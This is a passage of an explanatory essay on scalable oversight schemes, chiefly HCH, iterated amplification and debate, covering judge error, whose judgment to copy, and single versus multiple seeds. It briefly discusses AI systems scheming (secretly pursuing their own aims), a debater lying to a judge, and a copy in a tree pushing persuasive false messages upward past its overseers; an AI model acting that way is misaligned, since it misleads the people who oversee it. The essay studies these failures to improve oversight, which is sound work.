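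In Irving's debate, one debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and can replace H's answer with anything whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win if and only if some argument survives errors on an ε fraction of questions.

Suppose the defender claims that the first transit design breaks down less often. If the whole case rests on one leaf judgment about maintenance records, the attacker can win by replacing that answer. If spare-part orders and driver reports also support the claim separately, the attacker has to replace all three answers without exceeding ε.

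The attacker's set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of the attacker at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Judges can test the snapshot on random questions from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many. But the snapshot would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to fix this.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what μ should be. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally face, or of the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving says these are "super different". Suppose Hugh is wrong about 1% of everyday questions. A trained system may ask him questions so odd that they hardly ever come up in everyday life, and all of them could fall within that 1%, in which case he would be wrong about every question he received. Developers can learn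 the second distribution by recording what a trained system asks, but they still have to assume that Hugh answers most of those questions correctly.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions we'd want to ask have no known answers to compare with the human's. He also offered an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. Suppose the debate is about whether a certain program will ever stop running, and H can answer that question for any program. If the defender can't prove the answer independently, the attacker only has to corrupt H's answers about programs relevant to this one. Those are a tiny fraction of all programs, so even a very small ε would be enough.

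Irving replied that developers have roughly two options. In some cases, they can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams with more expertise and time, and if they also know μ, they can learn something about ε. Otherwise, they can set ε by what the task allows, raising it until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

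The reply leaves most of Wei Dai's objection unanswered. Comparing Hugh with a better-resourced team reveals only the errors that the team doesn't share, and if the team is a larger tree of Hughs, it will also leave out the water pipes. Raising ε until progress stops measures how much error the system can tolerate, which could be less than Hugh actually makes.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model needed a much more complex account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and many of these mistakes are close to random, whereas manipulation produces predictable errors in the same direction. Copying could blur this distinction, because a real Hugh is tired only on some days, but if every copy starts from Hugh on one of those days, every copy is tired. Developers could avoid this particular problem by training a model on transcripts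 from many different days.

### When amplification makes a judge worse

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that there is a threshold of judge ability below which debate amplifies the judge's biases. A judge above it can follow arguments they could never have come up with, and can check whether those arguments fit together and match the facts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn, in *Confirmation Bias*, that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in schemes of this kind.

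Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that simple majority voting makes weakly good judgments strong and weakly bad judgments worse. If each copy is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the copies err independently, a majority of 101 copies is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. So on any type of question that Hugh gets right slightly less than half the time, a large enough vote among such copies will almost certainly be wrong.

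Nobody has shown that debate works like this. Irving and Askell list several ways their intuition could fail. Debate could neither clearly help nor clearly harm across a very large region in between. The threshold could also vary so widely between questions that even quite strong judges would fall short on many of them. And if there is a threshold, they don't know whether people are above it.

One of their informal trials shows how a judge can go wrong without being biased. Two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science while a layperson judged. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the debater who was lying. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected this simple misunderstanding. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. If the first judge had been a seed, every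 copy might have misread the question the same way, but a better procedure could have helped all of them at once.

Testing judges runs into the same obstacle that Wei Dai raised about ε. Irving and Askell want to use debate on questions where there is no other source of truth, so nobody can check whether the judge was right. They propose starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. They leave it to experiments to settle whether someone who judges those questions well will also judge questions about values well.

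### Ten reports that share a premise

Even if every answer in the tree is reasonable, the Hugh who combines them can go wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), where AI agents do safety research. The agents' work would feed into an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Combining the evidence is hard because the pieces aren't independent. They share assumptions and methods, human reviewers share biases, and AI agents may share training data and even the same underlying model. An assessment that ignores this can be far too confident, even if no single piece of research contains a mistake.

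Suppose the Hugh at the top of the tree starts with even odds that a system is scheming, then receives ten reports, each of which would halve the odds on its own. If he treats them as independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024. If all ten rest on the same assumption and add nothing else, they provide only as much evidence as one report, so the odds should be 1 to 2, a 33% chance that the system is scheming. Hugh can't tell which case he is in from the reports' agreement, because they agree in both. He can ask a copy to look for a shared assumption, but if he has never thought to question it, the copy will probably miss it too.

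Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing schemes for supervising AI, including iterated amplification, don't have a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are correlated. Measuring the correlation between each pair of answers wouldn't always be enough, because a group of answers can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. Splitting up the question can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but some parts will need judgment calls on which experts disagree.

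In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that everyone missed at first. A city that built Hugh's tram line would find out about the water pipes as soon as the builders started digging. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety research can't rely on this, because developers might not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until after they had deployed a dangerous system.

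## Whose judgment should be copied?

Every copy of Hugh leaves out the water pipes because the original Hugh does, so a seed who makes fewer mistakes would help. Choosing a seed combines three questions: who judges well, whose values count, and who has the right to decide. For a city planning its trams, these may have different answers. A visiting engineer may estimate construction costs very well but have no stake in the result. A nurse who works nights depends on the last bus but may know nothing about those costs. The elected council may be worse at estimating than the engineer and need the bus less than the nurse, but it has the right to decide.

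Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, often leaves open whose values to use. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual definition of alignment doesn't specify this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, describes the question as under-examined. The best-known answers address whom an AI system should serve rather than who should seed HCH, so applying them to the seed is an extrapolation.

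### The person the system serves

Christiano usually has in mind the operator, the person who uses or runs the system. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who buys apples for H, not knowing that H prefers oranges, still counts as aligned. Christiano separates trying to do what H wants from working out which thing is right. An aligned AI can make moral mistakes, and correcting them is part of alignment only to the extent that it helps the AI try to do what H wants.

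One advantage of copying the operator is that nobody knows better what the operator wants. It also leaves the decision with whoever is already responsible for it. But an operator can be rash, ignorant or indifferent to everyone else, and the tree would copy those flaws too.

The operator and the seed can also be different people. A city could hire Hugh to answer questions for a system that serves the mayor. Hugh's copies would need to ask what the mayor would want, and each time one answered with his own preference instead, the system would serve the mayor a little less well. A seed in this position needs to understand other people and keep his own tastes out of his answers, which someone with good taste may not be able to do.

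It can be hard even to say who the operator is. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Geoffrey Miller asks whether it is the buyer, the most frequent user, the person the system could help or harm most, or whoever the company's lawyers think could bring the costliest lawsuit. He imagines a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. The toddler and the grandparent may depend on the robot most, and their interests can count for a great deal, but neither could be the seed because neither could split a hard question into easier ones.

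A commenter replied that an AI bought to help run traffic lights can simply follow its buyer. The commenter worried more about a system that a research lab builds without needing a buyer and that has a huge effect on the future. That distinction seems sensible, because laws and other institutions limit what the owner of some traffic lights can do.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell also write mostly about aligning AI with one individual because the problem is already hard for a single person, though they add that the group case still matters. Miller fears that researchers who think only about one user, or only about humanity as a whole, will overlook conflicts between families, companies, religions and countries that powerful AI could make worse.

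### The wise, the typical and the affected

The city could instead look for someone prudent and wise, as Christiano's condition on the human suggests. A wise seed might notice when a question is beyond them and give weight to people unlike themselves. But somebody has to recognise wisdom, and it is easy to see it in people who agree with us. Fame is a poor substitute for wisdom. Nobel laureates in physics are unusually clever, but a tree of copies already supplies extra thinking, and a physics prize is weak evidence of good character.

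Designers can test candidate judges and choose them by their record instead of their reputation. For example, they can ask a hundred people to estimate the costs of tram lines that other cities have already built, and see who comes closest. This is a good way to find out who judges well, at least about costs. But someone who predicts ridership perfectly may care very little about the people who can't afford a ticket, and a high score doesn't give anyone the right to decide for a city.

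A representative sample doesn't favour the values of experts, officials or the designers' friends. Its main difficulty is how it treats minorities. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities, and that one moderate answer can hide groups of people with incompatible values. If 5% of residents work nights, a random sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of including none of them. A sample of 100 will almost certainly include some, but the five or so night workers in it would still be outvoted on late bus services if the others didn't care about them.

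The people affected have a different claim to be copied, because they will live with the result. They may also notice things that others miss, and some philosophers make a stronger version of this argument for marginalised people. But who is affected depends on what the system recommends. Shopkeepers along the tram route will lose trade while builders dig up the road, and the recommendation determines whether those shopkeepers are in the north or the south. The designers would therefore need a fair idea of what the system will recommend before they could choose whose judgment to copy.

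Miller's military example is harder still. An AI gives tactical advice to a platoon of a few dozen soldiers, near a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians, many of whom have as much to lose as the platoon. No army would buy a system that gave all these people an equal say, though the laws of war already require armies to give civilians some protection. That suggests a compromise in which the system follows the operator's judgment within limits that protect everyone else. One of Miller's commenters proposed something similar, with human rights law as the limit.

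### Everyone

In 2004, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed including everybody. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want with better information. Arbital's later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice. There is none in the fridge, so you bring lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if they knew the orange juice was gone. Yudkowsky would have a very advanced AI work out what everyone alive would want if they knew all the facts it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better.

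The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that most people would want the same thing. For example, it should prevent a runaway machine from killing people, since nearly everyone would want that, but leave pizza toppings alone, since people would probably still disagree about them. The proposal also leans towards caution, and *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* quotes Yudkowsky's rule that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence".

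One argument for including everyone is that people could agree to it beforehand. Suppose Alice and Bob each want the AI to follow their own extrapolated wishes. Neither can easily win over Carol unless she expects one of them to end up agreeing with her. Including everyone is an obvious compromise, and it is easier to accept before anyone knows what the AI will conclude. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on the method that should settle it. The proposal is also meant to reduce programmers' temptation to take over the future for themselves.

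Including everyone doesn't correct the errors that everyone shares. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligent machine to pursue glorious deaths in battle. If most Greeks agreed with that goal, consulting all of them would not help. Yudkowsky relies on extrapolation to fix such mistakes, much as HCH relies on deliberation.

The method of combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. One proposal was to have representatives bargain, and to pick a dictator at random if they couldn't agree. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0, the lottery is worth

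0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. They would be better off with nothing at all, so the 1% could demand every resource there is in return for not creating hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and in a note from 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

They were not discussing HCH, but drawing one seed by lot amounts to picking a random dictator if the resulting system has enough power. With these numbers, drawing lots would be worse for almost everyone than not building the system, even though it gives everyone the same chance and looks fair.

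Yudkowsky considers his proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It is also impractical as a way to choose a seed, because nobody can collect careful transcripts from eight billion people, many of whom are small children. But a single seed could be asked to work out everyone's extrapolated wishes. The three questions would then have different answers: the council would decide what to ask, a tested judge would be the seed, and the judge's copies would try to work out what all the residents would want if they knew more.

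This division of labour is attractive, but it depends on the seed's restraint, because Hugh's copies would still decide which residents to ask about and how to weigh what they find.

### Superforecasters and superjudges

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", an idea they take from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Their skill came partly from particular methods and improved with practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there a year or two later.

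The superforecasters' continued accuracy matters because when many people take a test, some will score well by luck. If 1,000 people guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, about 21 of them will get 15 or more right. Someone who hired those 21 as seeds would be selecting for luck. Most of them would score below 15 on a second test with new questions.

Irving and Askell suggest several filters for finding good judges of debates. Experimenters could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of known experts. Ideally, a filter would work without known answers, but experimenters need some to test whether it works. Irving and Askell don't assume that good filters exist, and they warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges.

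Suppose ten candidates in a hundred know about the water pipes. A filter that scores candidates by their agreement with other judges will give those ten lower scores for being right. Comparing candidates with experts could favour those who share the experts' blind spots. Expertise is also an uncertain guide, since Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Copies of the people selected would then repeat their errors.

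Known answers are also hard to obtain. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, that experts have checked. Its datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, an invented language, but none is about moral questions. The experts marked only 222 of its 319 adapted medical exam items as reliable enough to use.

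The collection allows a stricter test. Most experiments record only whether a judge accepts or rejects a solution, so a judge who rejects a flawed proof for a silly reason is still scored as correct. If experts have written down where the flaw is, experimenters can check whether the judge found it. This is especially important for a seed, because one copy may use another copy's reason as evidence.

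### Checking an adviser who is usually right

In iterated amplification, the human spends much of the time reading and judging a model's answers. Recchia and colleagues tested a similar task in *Confirmation Bias*. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the UK and gave them 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates again. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into when checking its answer.

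The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, and people who didn't got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right, so participants would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it.

Their research often made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. The research still helped somewhat, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But a seed who treated finding no contradiction as confirmation would pass that habit on to every copy.

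These results are also discouraging for picking out superjudges. The standard deviation of people's accuracy was 6 percentage points with the list and 4 without it. Luck alone would produce a spread of about 6 points if everyone had a 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between people, and legal, medical and language experience did not clearly predict who did better. But the study wasn't a search for exceptional judges, and relying on the same adviser could have hidden real differences in skill.

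Accuracy on a test like this would be a poor filter anyway. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would score 75%, slightly above average, without checking anything. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar explains part of an influential earlier result, in which people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people could get that result by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, but this strategy provides less oversight as models improve. A test for seeds should therefore include plenty of cases where the adviser is wrong.

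Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and two-choice questions and say that expert judges might show less confirmation bias. Their main experiment also didn't include debate.

### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with judges who disagreed strongly to begin with. From 650 candidates in the US, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that researchers had already checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was correct half the time. There were 448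 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Mainstream judges finished 15.2 points lower after consultancy than after debate, and sceptics finished 4.7 points lower. The sceptics' difference is reported as not statistically significant in the paper's text (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

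The most useful finding for choosing a seed may be that judges' general beliefs made little difference to how well they assessed specific claims after a debate. On COVID-19, mainstream judges, who generally believed the scientific consensus, finished only two points ahead, a gap well within the range of chance, though anyone who wanted accurate answers would surely have picked them.

The procedure mattered more, and it may have changed which group did better. Under consultancy, the sceptics finished eight points ahead, though this difference could also be chance. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges abandoned the right answer in about 60% of sessions and sceptics in about 39%. A filter that tested people with one consultant might therefore choose different seeds from one that used debate, so designers should test candidates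 under the procedure they mean to use.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, instructed to adopt each participant's characteristics, such as age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the real people. After debates, however, the simulated judges agreed with the people they were imitating only about two-thirds of the time, where coin flips would agree half the time. This disagreement is acceptable if the aim is to get facts about masks right, but if the designers want to preserve a particular person's values, a simulation that often disagrees with that person has lost some of what they wanted to copy.

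### Should confident judges count for more?

Designers can give a judge's answers partial weight instead of accepting or rejecting the judge completely. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether weighting people's judgments by confidence would improve alignment. The weighting could count an answer less when the person is unsure of it, or count a person less when they are badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right.

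Weighting judges by accuracy can make a large difference. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, five others are each right 60% of the time, and all six err independently. If the five say yes and the one says no, the odds in favour of yes are 1.5⁵ to 9, or about 7.6 to 9. The single judge is slightly more likely to be right, even though an unweighted vote would favour yes by five to one.

The two experiments give reasons to be careful about weighting people by their own confidence. Recchia's participants often became more confident in wrong answers after researching them, so this method would have given those errors extra weight. Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate, barely better than that,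 and 0.335 after consultancy, a good deal worse. Weighting people by their past calibration looks more promising because it depends on their record rather than on how sure they feel, but building that record requires questions with known answers.

### From facts to moral questions

AISI's question about weights assumes that each of an AI's outputs has a true quality that someone could in theory know. Scoring Hugh's cost estimates relies on the same assumption, but nobody can score how he weighs the outlying districts against rush-hour capacity. If the designers gave one resident's answer to that question more weight than five other residents' answers, they would be deciding whose values count, not correcting for error. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

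Some results from factual tests should still carry over to moral questions. Moral questions have factual parts, and a seed needs to follow an argument, notice a contradiction and admit doubt whatever the subject. Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments could transfer between fields even where expertise doesn't. Someone who gives up a correct belief about masks whenever a fluent adviser disagrees probably won't be much firmer about fairness. So poor results on factual tests are a good reason to reject a seed, though good results are a much weaker reason to accept one.

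Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each and Recchia's participants did about 20 minutes of research, which is close to the 15 minutes that Ought imagined for each copy. A bigger difference is that these people chose between two answers someone else had supplied. A seed also has to think of subquestions, such as the one about the last bus, and neither experiment measured whether participants would have done so.

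Forecasters and judges of values also differ in the feedback they get. Forecasters learn whether the election or the war went as they predicted. Whole fields of science have rejected well-supported ideas, as Bowkis and colleagues note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, but later work has often corrected the mistake. A judge of values may never get such a correction. Riders can report that the tram is late, but no later event will show that the city should have cared more about the outlying districts.

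Irving and Askell describe one way to test moral judgment without knowing the right answer. In one experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical applicants either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed how likely employers were to respond. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have mattered. Experimenters could give a possible seed similar pairs that differ only in a detail that ought to be irrelevant, and see whether the answer changes.

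A judge could pass every test like this and still give night buses no weight, whoever asked for them. Somebody also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Most people would say a job applicant's name is irrelevant, but residents of a city might well disagree about whether a neighbourhood that has waited 20 years for a tram should get one before a new neighbourhood. If the test treats the wait as irrelevant, it will reject every candidate who thinks the wait matters, and the designers will have decided part of the city's transport policy while trying to find a consistent judge.

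## What changes when several people are the seed?

A city that can't choose between an engineer, a nurse and a council could copy more than one of them. The definition of HCH allows H to be a hand-picked team instead of an individual, and it allows different levels of the tree to use different people.

If the designers choose Alice, Bob and Carol, they could build a separate tree for each person and combine the final answers, or put all three in one tree at different nodes, the points where a copy receives a question. They could also make one person the main seed and let that person consult copies of the others, or have the group deliberate together and copy the group as a unit. Researchers have hardly compared these designs, so anyone choosing between them has to reason from how each one would run.

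### Separate trees

The designers give the question "Which transit design is better?" to a tree of Alices, a tree of Bobs and a tree of Carols. Each tree splits the question in its own way and returns an answer, without exchanging messages with the others. A rule such as majority vote then combines the three answers. In iterated amplification, developers would train three models, each on one person's transcripts.

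Disagreements come up only at the end, where they are settled by the rule, so the designers have a lot of influence when they choose it. Keeping the trees separate prevents a mistake in Bob's tree from affecting Alice's and lets everyone see when the trees' answers differ.

A vote on final answers ignores the reasons behind them. Suppose only the copies of Carol ask about the last bus, and they find that the more popular design would strand people who work nights. The copies of the other two people never considered this, and their trees outvote Carol's. The copies in each tree could read the other trees' reports and answer again, but the trees' errors would then no longer be independent.

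The answers may also be hard to combine. Alice's tree might return one design, Bob's a different one, and Carol's a request for another survey. The designers could hire someone to read all three reports and decide, but that person would settle every close case and might have more influence on the result than any of the three seeds.

### Different people in one tree

In a mixed tree, each question goes to one of the three people, either at random or by subject. Bob might get the questions about costs and Carol the ones about riders. Whoever receives a question either answers it or splits it into subquestions, which are assigned the same way.

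People can disagree whenever a question or an answer passes from one person to another. Whoever asked the question settles the disagreement, because they combine the answers. The person at the top therefore decides the final answer, but can only work with what the others send up.

A mixed tree can reach conclusions that none of its members would accept. Suppose a tram line will bring a benefit worth £1 million in 20 years, and will need £1 million of repairs in the same year. Bob discounts the future by 1% a year and Carol by 5%. Either of them, working alone, would say the two cancel out. But if Bob values the benefit and Carol values the repairs, he reports £820,000 in today's money and she reports £377,000. Alice subtracts the second figure from the first and concludes that the city gains £443,000. The designers could fix one discount rate for the whole tree, but they would have to notice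 the problem first, and they would be choosing the rate themselves.

People can also misunderstand each other. One veteran of many design teams wrote that ten people can design a better gadget than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole job. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as long on it. When Alice asks Bob which transit design is more "useful", he has 15 minutes to answer and may never learn what she meant by it.

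If developers distill everybody's transcripts into one model without recording who wrote what, the model may answer like Bob on one question and like Carol on the next. Labelling each transcript with its author's name would let the developers choose whom the model imitates.

### One seed with advisers

Hugh could remain in charge and ask copies of Alice, Bob or Carol for help. He splits the question and assigns some subquestions to specific advisers. A copy of the chosen adviser answers each one, perhaps with help from their own tree, and Hugh decides what to do with the advice.

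When an adviser tells Hugh something he doesn't believe or doesn't like, Hugh settles the disagreement, so his values still govern the result. This suits a system meant to serve him, because he can use Bob's knowledge of water pipes without adopting Bob's view of what a city owes its suburbs.

The weakness of this design is that Hugh has to know when to ask. If he has never thought about water pipes, he won't ask Bob about them. A standing rule could fix some of this. For example, every adviser could read Hugh's list of subquestions and add anything he has missed.

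Hugh also has to recognise good advice. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that someone who can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery in a field probably can't tell who else can. Asking another adviser repeats the problem. He gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract, where the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He has seen the same thing with product designers and programmers, though only in personal experience, not in a controlled comparison.

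### Copying a committee

Finally, the designers could have Alice, Bob and Carol work together as a committee. The committee receives a question, talks it over, and writes either an answer or a list of subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a copy of the whole committee. Developers train the model on what the committee writes.

When a committee is the seed, its members can disagree at every node, and they settle disagreements as they normally would, perhaps by persuasion, a vote or deference to a chair. Carol can mention the last bus as soon as the others forget it, so the group can correct a mistake before it spreads through the tree. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that people who talk through an answer may do better than people who only vote. They mention a task in which people answered separately, then pairs who disagreed discussed the question and could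 change their answers. The researchers who ran the task used these discussions to get better data.

Three people with 15 minutes, however, might spend most of it explaining the problem to each other. If Bob is the most confident speaker, the tree might behave as if Bob alone had seeded it, while using three people's time. Irving and Askell point to the Delphi technique as a more structured alternative. Experts usually answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds, which makes it harder for one person to dominate.

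The model learns only from what the committee writes down. If Carol reluctantly agrees and the committee writes only "build it", her reluctance won't be in the training data. The committee may also be inconsistent, since Alice could win the argument about fairness on Monday and lose it on Thursday.

Because distillation only needs questions and answers, a committee might not have to split questions in the early rounds. Its members could work on each question together, as experts normally do, for as long as necessary, and the model could imitate their answers. That would avoid some misunderstandings, but it would leave no transcript of smaller steps to check, and it wouldn't help with questions too large for the committee.

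### Do copies cooperate better than colleagues?

The main case for a single seed is that copies of one person want the same things. In 2022, Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and predicted that it would fail for the same reasons as real ones. Wei Dai replied in the comments that HCH differs from human organisations in two ways. The people in an organisation have different interests and values, even if most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so organisations have to limit how many they employ, while HCH can add as many coordinators as it needs.

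Wei Dai based this on economic theories of why firms exist and why markets fail. In these theories, inefficiency depends on people having different interests. For instance, a seller has a reason to exaggerate costs, so some deals that would benefit both sides don't happen. If everyone wanted the same outcome, most of these losses would go away. Copies of Hugh would not compete with each other to protect their departments or advance their careers.

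Copies of one person share only the values that aren't about themselves, though. If Hugh mostly wants an easy afternoon, each copy of Hugh wants an easy afternoon for himself.

Establishing good working habits also takes less work with a single seed. Developers can work out a detailed question-and-answer routine once, and every copy will use it. In an organisation, the work of training people in a routine grows with the number of people.

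Wentworth replied that organisations are held back more by a shortage of good ways to divide a problem, so that people can work on the parts separately and then fit them back together, than by conflicting interests. He thinks most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were basically on the same side, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

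Even people who share a goal need to find out how much their requests burden each other. One commenter described a shared house where, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the residents spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Later, each resident could do as they liked if they estimated their infection risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. Although the residents trusted each other to be honest, setting a price saved them a great deal of negotiation.

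Wentworth also explained how well-meaning copies in a tree could mislead one another. Suppose a copy near the bottom ignores its question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then gives a gripping argument for it. If the argument is persuasive enough, every copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones will reach the top.

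A single seed could make this worse, because an argument that fools one copy of Hugh will probably fool the others. In a tree seeded by several people, Bob might stop a message that Alice would have passed on.

Wei Dai still wanted to know why shared values and unlimited free labour wouldn't overcome the problems of real organisations. He doubted that experience with those organisations could answer this, since their members have reasons to claim more credit than they deserve. Wentworth thought small, friendly teams came close enough to be good evidence. Neither persuaded the other, and Wei Dai said he was fairly sceptical of HCH anyway.

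The dispute between Wei Dai and Wentworth matters more for whether HCH can work than for how many seeds it should have, because on coordination alone a single seed is better whoever is right. If Wei Dai is right, a single seed avoids a major source of waste. If Wentworth is right, copies of Hugh will have trouble communicating, but Alice, Bob and Carol will probably have at least as much trouble, and their interests may also conflict.

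Wentworth also cautioned anyone who wants to be that seed. He expects most people to think a society of themselves would work better than the societies we have, and he expects most of them to be wrong. When he imagined many copies of himself, he thought they would do fine, but mainly because they wouldn't use many of the copies.

### Ought's relay

Ought ran some of the earliest experiments on dividing thinking among people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists its work from about 2018 to 2020, including software for breaking questions into smaller ones and a study in which people evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time. In its best-known experiment, relay programming, people took turns writing a program to solve a mathematical puzzle. Each person worked for about ten minutes, then left notes for the next.

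In *solving math problems by relay*, a participant describes opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, the participant needed the full ten minutes to read it. The participant made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the participant could write without understanding the rest.

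A participant told Wentworth that people constantly repeated each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone in a few minutes.

These results suggest that a mixed tree would struggle if its members had only ten minutes each. They are weaker evidence about HCH in general, because each person in the relay took over the whole problem, whereas people in a tree receive separate questions. The participants were also different people, so the experiment couldn't show how well copies of one person would understand each other's notes.

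Copies of one person might do better because they would share habits and abbreviations. But one researcher thought it would be difficult to explain a solution even to a copy of himself. Before any relay took place, he had predicted that the participants would probably fail to solve a hard puzzle, though he would have been much more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes.

### Why a second opinion can be worth more than a second copy

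Different people can correct each other's systematic errors, which is the strongest reason to use several seeds. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when voting achieves this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of n voters is right with probability p. If n is odd and the voters err independently, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

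where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

If three voters are each independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time.

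Independence means that once we know the correct answer, learning that Alice got it wrong doesn't change the probability that Bob did. Copies of Hugh fail this condition on any question in his blind spot. Different people can fail it too, even if they have never spoken to each other. If Alice, Bob and Carol all take their passenger numbers from the same faulty survey, their three votes provide no more evidence than one.

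Now give each of the three seeds blind spots like Hugh's, so that each is always wrong on 10% of question types, and suppose that their blind spots are independent. Suppose also that each seed has enough copies to remove random errors. The majority gets a type wrong only if at least two seeds are blind to it, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

So the majority is wrong on 2.8% of types. A problem that needs ten correct answers of ten different types succeeds with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%, compared with about 35% for a single seed, no matter how many copies there are. Five seeds would raise the probability to about 92%.

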